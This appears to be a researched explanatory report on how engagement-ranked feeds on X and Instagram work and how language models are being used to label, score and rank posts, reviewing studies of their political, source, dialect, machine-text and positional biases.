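The conservative shift in opinion described earlier comes from this experiment. Among people who had used the time-ordered feed before the study, those assigned to the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Their party loyalties and feelings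 about the opposing party did not measurably change.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this at least partly to users' follow lists. People newly exposed to the algorithm began following more conservative activists, and afterwards the share of posts from conservative accounts in their time-ordered feeds was 9 percentage points higher. Lum and Lazovich had simulated this kind of contamination with invented accounts, and Gauthier and colleagues observed it in real users within seven weeks.

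Switching on and switching off may also have had different effects because the participants who had been using the time-ordered feed, only 24% of the total, had chosen it themselves and may differ from other users in ways the survey missed. The effects on opinion seem to come from Republicans and independents, since Democrats' views hardly moved.

### Does X's feed promote what angers people?

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) measured whether posts expressed the values that their readers hold. It did not measure anger, though many news reports based on it said in August 2026 that X promotes posts that make people angry.

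Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 American users in September and October 2024 about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and independence of thought. They then used a language model trained on human ratings to label the values expressed in posts from accounts those users followed, and checked which of these posts the "For You" feed was more likely to pick.

They compared the results with each user's own ranking of the values, using a correlation that runs from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). The posts available from followed accounts matched users' values moderately well, at 0.30, but the algorithm's selection from those posts correlated negatively with users' values, at −0.15. The algorithm increased the exposure of posts about security, tradition and following rules, and reduced that of posts about caring and dependability.

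The mismatch was mostly among Democrats, at −0.23, compared with −0.04 for Republicans. When the researchers repeated the study, they got −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans. The gap between the parties is therefore better established than the claim that X's feed works against everyone's values.

Users mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, whichever party they supported. Replies fitted less well, and among Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.07. Anger may explain this. If people often reply in order to argue, a ranker that gives replies a high weight will show them more posts like the ones they argued with. Epstein and colleagues cite a reply weight of up to 27 times that of a like. That is half of Messing's ratio, perhaps because Twitter changed the published file soon after its release, an update the Knight First Amendment Institute noted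 at the time.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement events, and the researchers had 961 labelled events from 149 people. If replies made up the same share of the labelled events, the analysis used only about 65 of them. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) goes further than the data when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, because the likes and reposts in the paper show the opposite pattern.

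The feed may also have changed since 2024. The Chinese site 凤凰网 reported in *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026) that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said the platform had adjusted its algorithm and that recommendations of "rage bait" had fallen roughly tenfold. Confirming this would require repeating the study on the current system.

### Do people want what they click on?

Platforms can answer criticism of engagement ranking by saying that the feed gives people what they choose. A person who asks for more science but spends the evening on celebrity gossip has arguably shown that they prefer the gossip. Economists call preferences inferred from choices "revealed preferences". On this view, critics of an engagement-ranked feed are really objecting to its readers' taste.

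Some evidence supports this defence. In Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with a time-ordered one, as Milli and colleagues note. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, people who switched to the algorithm were 5.2 percentage points less likely to cut back on X than those who stayed with time order. Users also rated tweets from the ranked feed slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, when Milli and colleagues asked them directly.

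The defence that engagement ranking gives users what they want fails for political tweets. Users rated the political tweets the ranking picked 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in their time-ordered feed. If the ranking had found the political tweets they wanted, they should have rated its picks higher. The same users rated both sets, so differences in taste between users can't explain the gap.

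Economists usually distrust survey answers, and that distrust is hard to dismiss when the only evidence is a rating. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* offers more than ratings because it also looks at what happened after people followed a recommendation. It describes two algorithms, one built to recommend what people actually wanted and the other what they ideally wanted.

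People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on their actual preferences, and they enjoyed them more. But they felt their time was better spent with those based on their ideal preferences, and were more willing to pay for that service and more inclined to use it again. A platform that wants to keep its users therefore has a commercial reason to care about their ideal preferences. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve retention.

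Ranking by stated preference has a drawback too. It can make a feed more pleasant partly by showing users less from people who disagree with them. Milli and colleagues simulated this kind of ranking by taking the roughly 20 tweets each user had rated and keeping the ten the user most wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked one, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. It also contained less hostility towards the user's own side, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

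The simulation had only 20 tweets per user, and the engagement ranking had picked about half of them. Users might have welcomed civil posts from their opponents if the pool had held more of them. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between tweets that users wanted equally by favouring the less hostile one, hostility fell sharply and the feed did not fill up with posts from the user's own side. That version depends on a judgment that hostility is bad, which came from the researchers rather than the users.

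Platforms already mix clicks with stated preferences, such as presses of a "not interested" button. X adds its predictions of those presses to the same sum as likes and replies. The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed a similar term in Twitter's 2023 formula because it lets people train the feed to leave out what they don't want. But a reader who is drawn into an argument and later regrets it may never press the button.

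Some preferences don't fit into the formula. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) distinguished between posts that attract engagement and posts that an ideal feed would put first. They described that ideal feed in terms of its overall balance and diversity, and weighed trustworthiness against relevance. A weighted sum scores one post at a time, so it can't capture preferences about the feed as a whole. A user can tell X that a particular complaint about parking charges is unwelcome, but the published formula includes no signal for wanting only one such post a day.

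## Where do language models now judge content in real feeds?

An LLM could judge some of what X's weighted sum leaves out, such as whether a complaint about parking charges is accurate. Both X and Meta have announced plans to bring such models into their feeds. Bekavac and Mayer quote Mark Zuckerberg telling investors that Meta was "working on merging LLMs with the recommendation systems" behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Elon Musk said in May 2025 that a "lightweight version of Grok" would replace X's algorithm, and has also promised that Grok would read every post. But these statements don't establish whether an LLM's assessment of a post will affect its rank, because "LLM ranking" can mean at least four things.

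### Four jobs for a language model

| The model's job | What it produces | Does its judgment replace engagement? |
|---|---|---|
| Predict engagement, using the architecture of an LLM | The chance that a user will like, reply and so on | No |
| Annotate posts | Labels and scores | Only if a later filter or formula uses them |
| Order a list of posts | A ranking | Yes, within the list it receives |
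| Carry out a user's written request | Search terms, labels or a ranking | Only if the model also judges the posts |

Annotating each post once takes much less computation than having a model judge posts afresh for each viewer. An independent blog, *X's Reply-spam it's limited, you deserve to know why* (2026), cites a figure of more than 100 million posts a day for X. Labelling each of 100 million posts once would take 100 million judgments. Judging 1,700 candidates for each of 100 million viewers would take 170 billion, even if each viewer opened the feed only once. In X's September 2025 code, Grok's labels come from a cache with one set per post. Every viewer's feed uses the same labels, so a single misjudgment can affect a post in all of them.

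A model that orders a list directly processes all the posts together, so its judgment of one post can depend on which others are in the list. The notes to X's May 2026 release describe a ranker that avoids this problem. Candidates cannot influence each other, so a post gets the same score whatever else is in the batch. The notes mention no step in which an LLM orders a list.

### A ranker built like Grok

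X ranks its feed with Phoenix, a transformer it adapted from Grok-1, which Musk's company xAI had released openly. A transformer processes a sequence and lets each item draw on others in it. While a chatbot's transformer processes text to predict the next word, Phoenix processes the viewer's past likes, replies and shares together with the candidate posts to predict what the viewer will do.

Phoenix may not need to use a post's content. According to X's notes, it looks up its internal representations through hash functions, which suit identifiers such as account numbers better than sentences. If thousands of people who like canal photographs have also liked the picture of the bridge at sunset, such a network could learn to show it to another canal enthusiast without detecting the bridge.

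Musk's phrase "lightweight version of Grok" thus describes Phoenix's design fairly but is misleading about its job. In December 2025 he also announced that a new Grok model would power a "fully completed" algorithm. When X published its rewritten code the following month, the shared name confused even specialists. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the computational social scientist Gregor Wiedemann calls the ranking model itself Grok. According to the introduction to his assessment, it is unclear what role Grok plays in prioritising posts.

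Wiedemann mainly argues that Musk no longer needs to have his political views written into the code, because a model trained on attention will learn by itself that anger keeps people on the platform. He is right that a ranker can acquire a political preference without reading the posts, if one side's posts draw more reactions. But this is his expert opinion, and the code he assessed didn't include the weights that turn predicted reactions into a ranking. Someone would have to measure the feed to find out whether it has the bias he describes.

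X says it has eliminated every hand-engineered feature and most heuristics, which are rules of thumb that engineers write. One code walk-through, *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, contrasts the May release with Twitter's 2023 code, which had hundreds of hand-engineered features. Yet people at X still choose the weights, and the release has separate adjustments for repeated authors and for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. In *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, Mehmet Aras also found a step that can attach a guess at the viewer's gender, with a confidence score, to a feed request. The public code doesn't show how X uses the guess.

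X's next announced change would still rely on predicted behaviour. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reports that Musk said in October 2026 that the company was developing models to better predict viewing time and completed reading. Finishing a post may be better evidence of interest than liking it, but people also finish posts that appal them, and a model can predict reading time without assessing whether that time was well spent.

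### Grox and the posts it reads

Musk promised that Grok would read every post. The closest thing to this in the public code is a separate service called Grox, which uses a version of Grok that handles text and images to classify new posts as they arrive. According to X's notes, its tasks include detecting spam, classifying posts by topic and enforcing the platform's rules.

X used machine classifiers before Grok. The 2023 release included code for training an abuse classifier, a smaller language model that learned eight enforcement labels from examples. Adding a category to such a classifier normally means collecting more examples and retraining it. With an LLM, an engineer can often add one by rewriting the instructions, which makes editorial categories easier to introduce and change. By September 2025, X's code could hold 13 Grok annotations per post, including a "sunny score".

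Aras lists what one Grox classifier returns for a post in the May 2026 code:

- a quality score
- a slop score
- a description, tags and topic categories
- a score related to minors
- whether Grok may edit the image

"Slop" is slang for low-effort content, often made by AI. The slop and quality scores look like editorial judgments that Mr. Gates might have written on rejected copy. But the file that produces them is called "banger_initial_screen", and a "banger" is slang for a post that does extremely well. Grok may therefore be partly predicting popularity, which would make "quality" another forecast of engagement, based on the post instead of the viewer's history. The file name is weak evidence, and the prompt that could confirm or rule out this reading is missing from the release. *X's Reply-spam it's limited, you deserve to know why* notes that X also left its prompts out of the August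 release, saying this would "reduce gameability".

Grok's training could also affect these scores. In June 2025, Musk asked users for "divisive facts" to train Grok on, by which he meant politically incorrect but true statements. The public code doesn't show whether any of them influenced the version that labels posts.

A second Grox classifier rates replies from 0 to 3, taking the surrounding conversation into account. With only four grades, many replies under a popular post would tie, so X would need another signal to break the ties. Aras could not tell from the code where X uses the score.

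### How a label can change a feed

The September 2025 code includes three ways for a Grok label to affect a viewer's feed, all off by default. A filter can remove the post, a multiplier can change its score, or the ranker can use the label as another input when it predicts engagement.

The same label can have opposite effects depending on how the ranker uses it. Suppose Grok gives a post a high slop score. If the ranker responded by applying a multiplier of 0.5, the post's ranking score would halve, whatever readers think of the post. If the slop score were an input to an engagement model instead, it would matter only if it helped predict what people will do, and the model would learn to show more slop to a viewer who tends to like it. A feed that uses an LLM's quality judgments therefore doesn't necessarily favour quality.

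It is still unclear which of these routes, if any, X uses for the quality and slop scores in the 2026 code. Some other labels are more clearly connected to what people see. With the August release, X introduced a tool called "Under the Hood" that lets some users download the labels that might limit the visibility of their account or posts.

The blog on reply spam reports that Grox can apply its own label to replies it identifies as risky. X exempts accounts that rank highly in its network or have a grey badge, which it gives to governments and multilateral organisations. This is one blog's reading of the code and needs confirmation. If it is right, a ministry's reply could escape a check that an ordinary user's identical reply would fail. Even an impartial model would not remove that preference, because it comes from the rule about who gets checked.

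X has reportedly kept revising such exemptions. From 24 November 2026, it did not apply its spam labels to a person's reply if the original post had mentioned them by name. These labels cover very fast replies and ones that look like "LLM slop". In early December, X reportedly extended the exemption to people answering someone who had replied to them, although a week earlier its own test had treated such replies as not exempt. The change protects conversation from the model's mistakes and did not require altering the model.

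### Labels that cancel predicted engagement

X has also built labels for posts that solicit replies, shares or clicks. It was already using Grok to detect this behaviour in July, when *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that X was removing accounts from its revenue-sharing programme for soliciting engagement. While that penalty affected creators' earnings, the new labels could affect where their posts appear.

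X reportedly added the labels on 19 November but kept them switched off at first. By early December, its code was reportedly looking them up for the top 200 candidate posts each time it built a feed. According to X's description, the ranking ignores predicted replies to a post labelled for soliciting replies. Similar labels cover clicks and shares, including copied links, and a post with the reply label now gets the click label too.

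It is unclear whether this rule is active. The surrounding code is reportedly switched on, and X would have little reason to look up 200 labels and then ignore them. But the final switch inside the ranking step is missing from the repository, so the public code doesn't show whether labelled posts are losing points.

The effect could be large. Suppose the parking complaint ends with "Reply if you agree", and Grok labels it as soliciting replies. Under X's August weights, predicted replies supply 0.20 of the complaint's score of 0.22. The label would remove that 0.20, leaving 0.02, well below the bridge photograph's 0.10, even though Phoenix still predicts just as many replies.

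In this arrangement, model judgment determines which engagement counts. A post's loss grows with the number of replies it would have drawn, starting from almost nothing for a post that would have drawn none. Engagement also remains important in choosing the 200 posts whose labels X looks up.

There is a good argument for this rule. X counts a predicted reply as evidence that a post is worth showing, and an author who begs for replies weakens that evidence. But it is hard to decide what counts as begging. A family that asks people to share a photograph of a missing teenager is soliciting engagement, and so is a historian who ends a post with a question. Most people would probably want a feed to treat them differently from an account that posts "like if you agree" all day. Without the prompt, outsiders can't tell how Grok is told to handle such cases, so they would have to test it with examples.

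X has reportedly also built, but not switched on, a 70% cut for posts labeled "negativity" in its code. The cut would reportedly apply to posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow that get more than seven reposts per 100 likes, or far more link clicks than usual, so X wouldn't need a model to assess the text. A flood warning that people repost without liking could count as negative, while an insult that people like but don't repost could avoid the cut.

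### Instagram's informativeness score

Meta describes one LLM signal more explicitly than X describes its quality scores. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, a public description updated on 29 June 2026, covers the posts that Instagram suggests to users. Its list of significant predictions includes "How informative a post is". Meta lists only one signal for this prediction and describes that signal as "purely generated by LLM to assess the post's content quality".

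Most of the other entries predict engagement, such as how likely a user is to click to comment on a post or turn on a video's sound. One predicts whether a user would press "Interested" if Instagram offered the choice, which is closer to a stated preference. Instagram therefore uses all three kinds of signal for one set of recommendations. Meta doesn't publish their weights, so it's unclear from the list whether informativeness often changes the order or only separates posts that are otherwise nearly tied.

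An invented formula shows how much depends on the weight. Suppose Instagram adds an informativeness score, multiplied by some weight, to a score for engagement:

| Post | Engagement score | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge photograph | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| Parking complaint | 0.08 | 0.7 |

The complaint scores 0.03 lower on engagement and 0.6 higher on informativeness, so it ranks first once the weight on informativeness exceeds 0.03 ÷ 0.6 = 0.05. At any lower weight, the LLM's scores don't change which post comes first.

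Other predictions on Meta's list use signals about the viewer, such as how many videos someone plays with sound on in a week, but Meta names no such signal for informativeness. If the list is complete, a post about how suspension bridges work gets the same score for a retired bridge engineer as for someone who knows little about bridges. How much a post informs someone depends on what they already know, so the score may work better as a judgment of how much information a post contains than as a prediction of what a particular person will learn.

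Meta also seems to treat informativeness as a measure of quality, though a good joke or photograph may contain hardly any information. If the LLM takes the word literally, the signal would favour explainers over art whenever the ranker gives it positive weight. The LLM might have instructions to judge photographs by other standards, but Meta's description doesn't include any.

The system that Meta describes here handles suggested content, while a separate description covers posts from accounts a user follows. The informativeness score is therefore likely to matter most to accounts trying to reach people who don't already follow them. A low score could take away much of the audience of a newcomer who depends on recommendations, while a photographer whose followers already see the work may hardly notice it.

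Zuckerberg's stated plan to merge LLMs with Meta's recommenders could lead to more scores of this kind. It could equally lead to rankers like Phoenix, which use an LLM's architecture to predict engagement more accurately. The two outcomes would give model judgment very different amounts of influence.

### Feeds that take written requests

A feed that takes written requests lets the user set the criterion, but a model still has to interpret it. If someone asks for "more local politics, less shouting", an LLM could turn "more local politics" into a topic and a place name, then leave an ordinary ranker to order the matching posts by predicted engagement. The LLM would then have translated the request without judging any posts, and a heated argument about the council may still come first.

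The second half is harder to translate because it requires assessing the tone of each post. If an LLM does that, what it counts as shouting affects what the user sees. It might penalise insults, capital letters or any harsh criticism of the mayor, though the user may have meant only insults.

Even when an LLM judges the posts, other people's engagement can influence the order. Bonsai's ranking, for example, includes a popularity term, but users set its weight themselves, which at least makes the trade-off visible.

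Platforms have long offered simpler written controls. Instagram lets users hide recommendations that contain chosen words, phrases or emojis, and X filters out posts with keywords the viewer has muted. Muting "parking" hides the news that the council has scrapped parking charges but lets through a rant about "meters". An LLM could probably handle both posts more sensibly, but users may have to guess why it hid a post, whereas they can see exactly why a keyword filter did.

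Written requests could also shape other people's feeds. Bluesky users can already build and share feeds, so one person's request could become a feed that thousands of people follow. That person would act as its editor, and the wording of the request would specify how posts are ranked. If the request were for "serious news", subscribers would get the model's interpretation of an instruction they had not written and might never have read.

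The candidate pool also limits what a request can achieve. If a user asks for calm posts about the council but the pool contains only furious ones, the ranker can show only the least furious of them or nothing about the council.

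## What do language models favour when they choose or rank content?

A written request never covers everything, so the model has to decide the rest. *Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) tested six prompts on GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The simplest was "Rank these posts." The other five asked for posts that would be popular, engaging, informative, controversial or interesting to a general audience. Each time, a model received the text of 100 posts from Twitter, Bluesky or Reddit, without author names or like counts, and returned its top ten. The models picked 54,000 posts in all.

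Under nearly every prompt, the picks were more polarised than the pool. On Twitter, the average polarisation score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.45 in the pool and about 0.65 among the picks. Across the three platforms, the bare request produced a stronger tilt towards polarised posts than the request for engaging posts did, so leaving out the criterion did not make the ranking neutral.

But the polarisation scores may largely reflect whether a post is about the news. One classifier supplied both these scores and the topic labels, and on each platform the average score was close to the share of posts about news and social issues: 0.45 and 45% on Twitter, 0.80 and 78% on Bluesky, and 0.82 and 82% on Reddit. A model that preferred news to diary entries would therefore also have appeared to prefer polarised posts.

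The same team's second experiment supports that reading. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, November 2026), three models chose from 10,000 Twitter posts by 1,000 people who had reported their age, politics and other details in a survey. Under the bare request, the share of posts about news and social issues was 27.6 percentage points higher among those the models picked than among those they passed over. The models also favoured longer, more negative and more opinionated posts, and avoided posts that mentioned another user. These tendencies are good candidates for editorial values because they appeared in models from three companies and the researchers had shuffled the posts.

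### Left, right and the missing middle

The two experiments' results on politics partly conflict. The table shows how many percentage points each group gained or lost when models saw only the text, averaged over all models and prompts. The April figures compare the posts the models picked with the whole pool, and the November figures compare them with the posts the models did not pick.

| Author's leaning | April | November |
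|---|---|---|
| Left | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Centre | not reported | −4.9 |
| Centre-right | not reported | −2.4 |
| Right | −4.2 | +2.6 |
| Unknown | −5.0 | no such group |

November's political labels are more reliable. In April, two other language models guessed each author's politics from a profile and some posts, and 37% of the pool had no label. People who post openly about politics are easier to label, so the guess could depend on the same words that got a post picked. Right-leaning authors also outnumbered left-leaning ones by more than two to one in April's pool, while November's pool had two left-leaning authors for every right-leaning one.

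Left-leaning authors gained in both experiments. In November, their gain was still significant for all three models after Pagan and colleagues controlled for topic, length, tone and similar features. The gain for right-leaning authors was not significant for any model after the same controls, and moderates lost ground.

The prompt's influence on this lean is well established, because the experimenters changed only the prompt. In April, the left's advantage reached 16.7 points with the prompt for controversial posts and nearly vanished with the prompt for popular ones. The cause of the lean itself is less clear. Pagan and colleagues suspect that the models learned it from similar training text, but they did not test this by varying the training.

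### The name on the story

A ranker's input may also include the name of a story's publisher. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models*, asked nine models to rate the credibility of news outlets. The models could rate most of them, but the larger models more often gave no rating because they had too little information. A platform that used such ratings would have to pick a default score for unfamiliar outlets, and a low default would penalise a careful local paper for being little known.

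A rating also can't show whether the model would treat the same article differently under another outlet's name. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) tested this with 12 models in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*. They wrote pairs of news stories with the same meaning, put a different outlet's name on each, and asked which story had higher journalistic standards. Several models consistently favoured certain outlets. Preferences were stronger in larger models, and models with strong preferences tended to rank the outlets similarly.

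Khan and colleagues then tested models on real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on the same event. For each event, a model had to choose one of three articles. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlet names, the models picked right-leaning articles more often if they carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Part of the apparent dislike of conservative content is therefore a preference for certain publishers.

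This preference is an editorial value under the definition used here, because it persists when the content is the same. It can be reasonable, since an outlet's record is evidence about a story that readers can't check, and many readers would want a ranker to use it. But it would also rank a sound report from an unfamiliar site below an identical one from a famous paper.

The models' rankings seem to depend more on an outlet's reputation than on its fame. Khan and colleagues counted how often outlets' names appear with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text. Fox News appears often but ranked low, while the BBC and CNN appear less often and ranked high. When they replaced outlet names with follower counts, some models favoured sources with more followers and others favoured those with fewer.

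Later training can change these preferences. Khan and colleagues compared two models built from the same version of Llama but trained differently afterwards, and found that their preferences differed markedly. They didn't establish which training examples cause a model to favour a particular outlet.

The form of a source's name also matters, and on a social feed it is usually an account handle. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when shown its full name, but in only 53% when shown its X handle, @apfactcheck. An outlet could therefore lose its advantage when it posts on X, and an impostor with a convincing handle might gain one.

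Popularity can affect how models rank individual authors' posts when the prompt includes engagement data. In the November experiment, like counts explained 0.3% of the variation in which posts the models picked when they saw only text, and 2.3% when they also saw the likes. Adding like counts to the prompt therefore brings back some of the engagement ranking that the model's judgment was meant to replace.

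### The same statement from another country

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) varied the supposed author of a statement instead of the outlet. Four models wrote 4,800 statements on 24 contentious topics, and the same models then rated how much they agreed with each one. The prompt either named no author or named one of nine, such as "a person from China" or another language model. Average agreement was above 90% when no author was named, which is less surprising given that the models were rating one another's writing.

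All four models agreed less with a statement when the prompt attributed it to a person from China. The drop was largest in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, at about 6 percentage points overall and 24 points on politics and international relations. Naming the USA could also lower agreement. Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of universal public healthcare fell from 95% when the author was "a person" to 0% when the author was "a person from the USA".

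Germani and Spitale suggest that the models expect people to share their government's position and mark down statements that don't fit that expectation. The models' written explanations are consistent with this: Grok 2, for example, objected that the healthcare statement did not match the American system. But such explanations can only suggest a cause, not establish it. Germani and Spitale also suggest that later training may have taught the models to be cautious about official positions. Neither hypothesis has been tested.

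If the first explanation is right, a ranker given an author's country could penalise dissidents in particular. For example, a Chinese user who argues for Taiwan's independence would get a lower score than a French user who posts the same words. However, the experiment measured agreement, and the effect might not appear when a model is asked whether a post is informative.

### Dialect and identity

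The way people write can also reveal who they are. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) tested whether models associate dialect speakers with particular traits, and whether dialect affects models' decisions about people. In the association test, 117 of 120 combinations showed significant bias. The models mostly reproduced human stereotypes, including the favourable one that dialect speakers are friendly. This suggests that the models learned the stereotypes from human writing, but doesn't prove it.

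The bias was often stronger when the prompt named the dialect than when it only showed text in dialect. A feed ranker would usually have only the text, because few people state their dialect in a post. This research did not involve ranking posts, so it is a reason to test rankers with dialect but does not prove that they will rank dialect posts lower.

The November experiment gives more direct evidence of how a ranker can disadvantage a group without using any information about it. News and social issues made up 15.3% of posts by authors aged 18 to 24 and 48.7% of posts by those aged 65 and over. Suppose a model that doesn't know the authors' ages picks one in five of these posts and one in twenty of all others. From 100 posts by each group, it would pick about 7 by the younger authors and 12 by the older ones.

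The actual models favoured the oldest authors, by 3.5 percentage points on average. Black authors' share of the picked posts was 1.6 to 2.7 points lower than their share of the rejected posts. After the researchers controlled for topic, length and other measured features, this gap remained significant only for Claude. The gap still matters in the other two models, because members of a group get less exposure if a ranker favours topics and styles that the group uses less.

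These gaps appeared even when the models had only the text, so hiding the authors' identities would not have prevented them. Once the models had the text and engagement data, adding each author's race, age and politics changed their picks comparatively little. The models may infer some of these traits from the writing. When the researchers asked Claude to guess authors' race from single posts, it correctly identified only 17% of the Black authors. However, a model could use a pattern in ranking that it fails to report when asked.

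### Machine-written text

An LLM ranker may also favour posts that another LLM helped to write. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, had five models choose between a real description of a product, research paper or film and a language model's description of the same item. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, later rebuilt the results from the team's public data. For products, the five models picked GPT-4's version between 77% and 95% of the time, while people picked it 36% of the time.

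The earlier version of *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) prompted the model to choose which product it would recommend to a client, not which description was better written. Both descriptions were of the same product, so the prose should hardly have mattered.

For products, the human choices are evidence against the explanation that GPT-4 simply wrote better descriptions. The human-written descriptions were also a fair comparison. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reply to Yu et al* that they came from real shopping sites, where sellers often hire professional writers. Quality is harder to rule out as an explanation for research papers. In the 2024 version, people chose GPT-4's abstracts 60% of the time, not very far below the 77% when GPT-4 chose. Those people were a small group of research assistants, so the comparison between human and GPT-4 choices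 is only rough, even for products.

If models favoured their own writing, Grok would lift posts that people had drafted with Grok. Żatuchin tested for this by comparing how often models chose their own descriptions with how often they chose one another's. For products, the averages were 78.8% and 77.5%. Across all three kinds of item, the own-model advantage was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. These results are consistent with a shared preference for machine-written prose, though they can't exclude a small preference for a model's own. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that interest, but anyone can repeat the calculation from the public counts.

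The best evidence on why models favour machine-written text comes from retrievers, smaller neural networks that find documents for a search engine. Dai and colleagues reported that retrievers favour machine-written passages over human ones with the same meaning. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) reproduced that result, but found that retrievers not yet trained on examples of relevant documents had no common preference. One of them, E5, favoured machine text on one collection and human text on another before this training, and machine text on both afterwards.

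The preference for machine-written text isn't inevitable, at least in retrievers, and training can produce it. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) attributes it to certain surface features that go together with relevance in the training examples. The retriever learns to use these features as a shortcut, which favours machine-written text because it tends to have them.

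The cause has not been established for the chat models that Laurito and colleagues tested. The researchers suggest a kind of halo effect, in which familiar prose leads a model to rate whatever it describes more highly. Żatuchin cites a related finding by Wataoka and colleagues that model judges gave higher scores to text that was more predictable to them, regardless of who wrote it.

On a social feed, a preference like this would reward people who run their posts through a chatbot before publishing. It could also make a label such as X's "slop" score less reliable if Grok shared the preference and rated fluent filler highly.

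### When the order of the list decides

Laurito and colleagues showed each pair of descriptions in both orders because models often choose by position. In the 27 runs that Żatuchin could check, the median share of items decided by order alone was 40%. The favoured position varies. Llama 3.1 70B chose the first text 92% of the time in one run, while GPT-3.5 chose the second about 90% of the time in another.

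Researchers have to vary the order of the texts before calling a model's preference an editorial value. A preference for the BBC persists whatever the order, but a preference for whichever text comes first is a measurement error, and swapping the texts moves the advantage to the other one.

Showing both orders cancels the advantage but also hides part of the real preference. Laurito and colleagues give an example in the 2024 version. Suppose a model takes the first text in 80% of choices whatever it says, and picks the machine-written text in 90% of the rest. Over both orders, it will pick the machine-written text at a rate of

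0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

The results would show a mild 58% preference for machine text, even though the model favours it 90% of the time when it chooses by content. In the real data, Llama 3.1 70B similarly chose its own product descriptions 63% of the time overall, but 83% of the time among items where the order made no difference.

Longer lists have the same problem. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) gave three small models lists of 25 films or books to rank for a user, and repeated each task with 20 shuffles of the list. They read the rankings from the models' probabilities, so the same list in the same order always gave the same result. On average, the rankings from two shuffles differed on the order of 15% to 21% of item pairs.

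They also tried three remedies. One had the model pick the best item, removed it, reshuffled the rest and repeated the process. That cut the share of swapped pairs to between 8% and 12%, but it needed 25 passes through the model instead of one. Another remedy, which estimates each position's advantage and corrects for it, gave items in every starting position a nearly equal chance of reaching the top five in the setting they plotted. Yet between 44% and 47% of pairs swapped places from one shuffle to the next, close to the 50% expected by chance. A ranker can therefore treat positions fairly on average while each post's place in the ranking remains arbitrary.

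Telling GPT and Llama models that the items were in random order didn't remove the bias either (Brucks and Toubia, 2025, *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*). Changing the ranker's design is more promising. *Ranked by Position* (2026) moved a single irrelevant film through every place in the list and recorded where it ended up. The film's average rank varied by 3.09 places in an ordinary model and by 0.06 in a ranker built to ignore position.

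*LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) suggests that positional bias may come from the models' architecture and from training lists in which the relevant items tend to be near the top. The training lists could not explain every case, because one of the small models that Bito and colleagues tested favoured later positions.

In a live feed, this error can turn into an editorial value. Researchers shuffle their lists, but a platform might pass posts to the model in order of predicted engagement or newest first. A model that favours the top of the list would then consistently favour popular or recent posts. The same thing happens when a model fails to return a usable ranking and the system keeps the original order. Anyone who looked only at the finished feed might mistake the result for the model's preference for certain content.

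### Do models have stable values?

A tendency that remains after shuffling might still appear only when the question is asked in one way. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger and colleagues (2024) found that language models' answers to political questionnaires changed with the format of the question, for instance when a model could write freely instead of having to choose a listed option. A model's score on such a questionnaire may therefore be a poor predictor of what it would do elsewhere.

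Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found more consistency. They gave models many forced choices between outcomes and checked whether a single scale of worth could account for all the answers. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which builds on their method, describes the scale as a Thurstonian model, after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. In its usual form, the chance of choosing A over B is

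P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here μ is an option's average worth, σ measures how much that worth varies from one choice to the next, and Φ is the normal distribution function, which converts the fraction into a probability. If the fraction equals 1, the model picks A 84% of the time. It can therefore reverse its usual choice about one time in six and still fit the scale. A model that usually picked A over B, B over C and C over A would not fit. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit improved as models became more capable.

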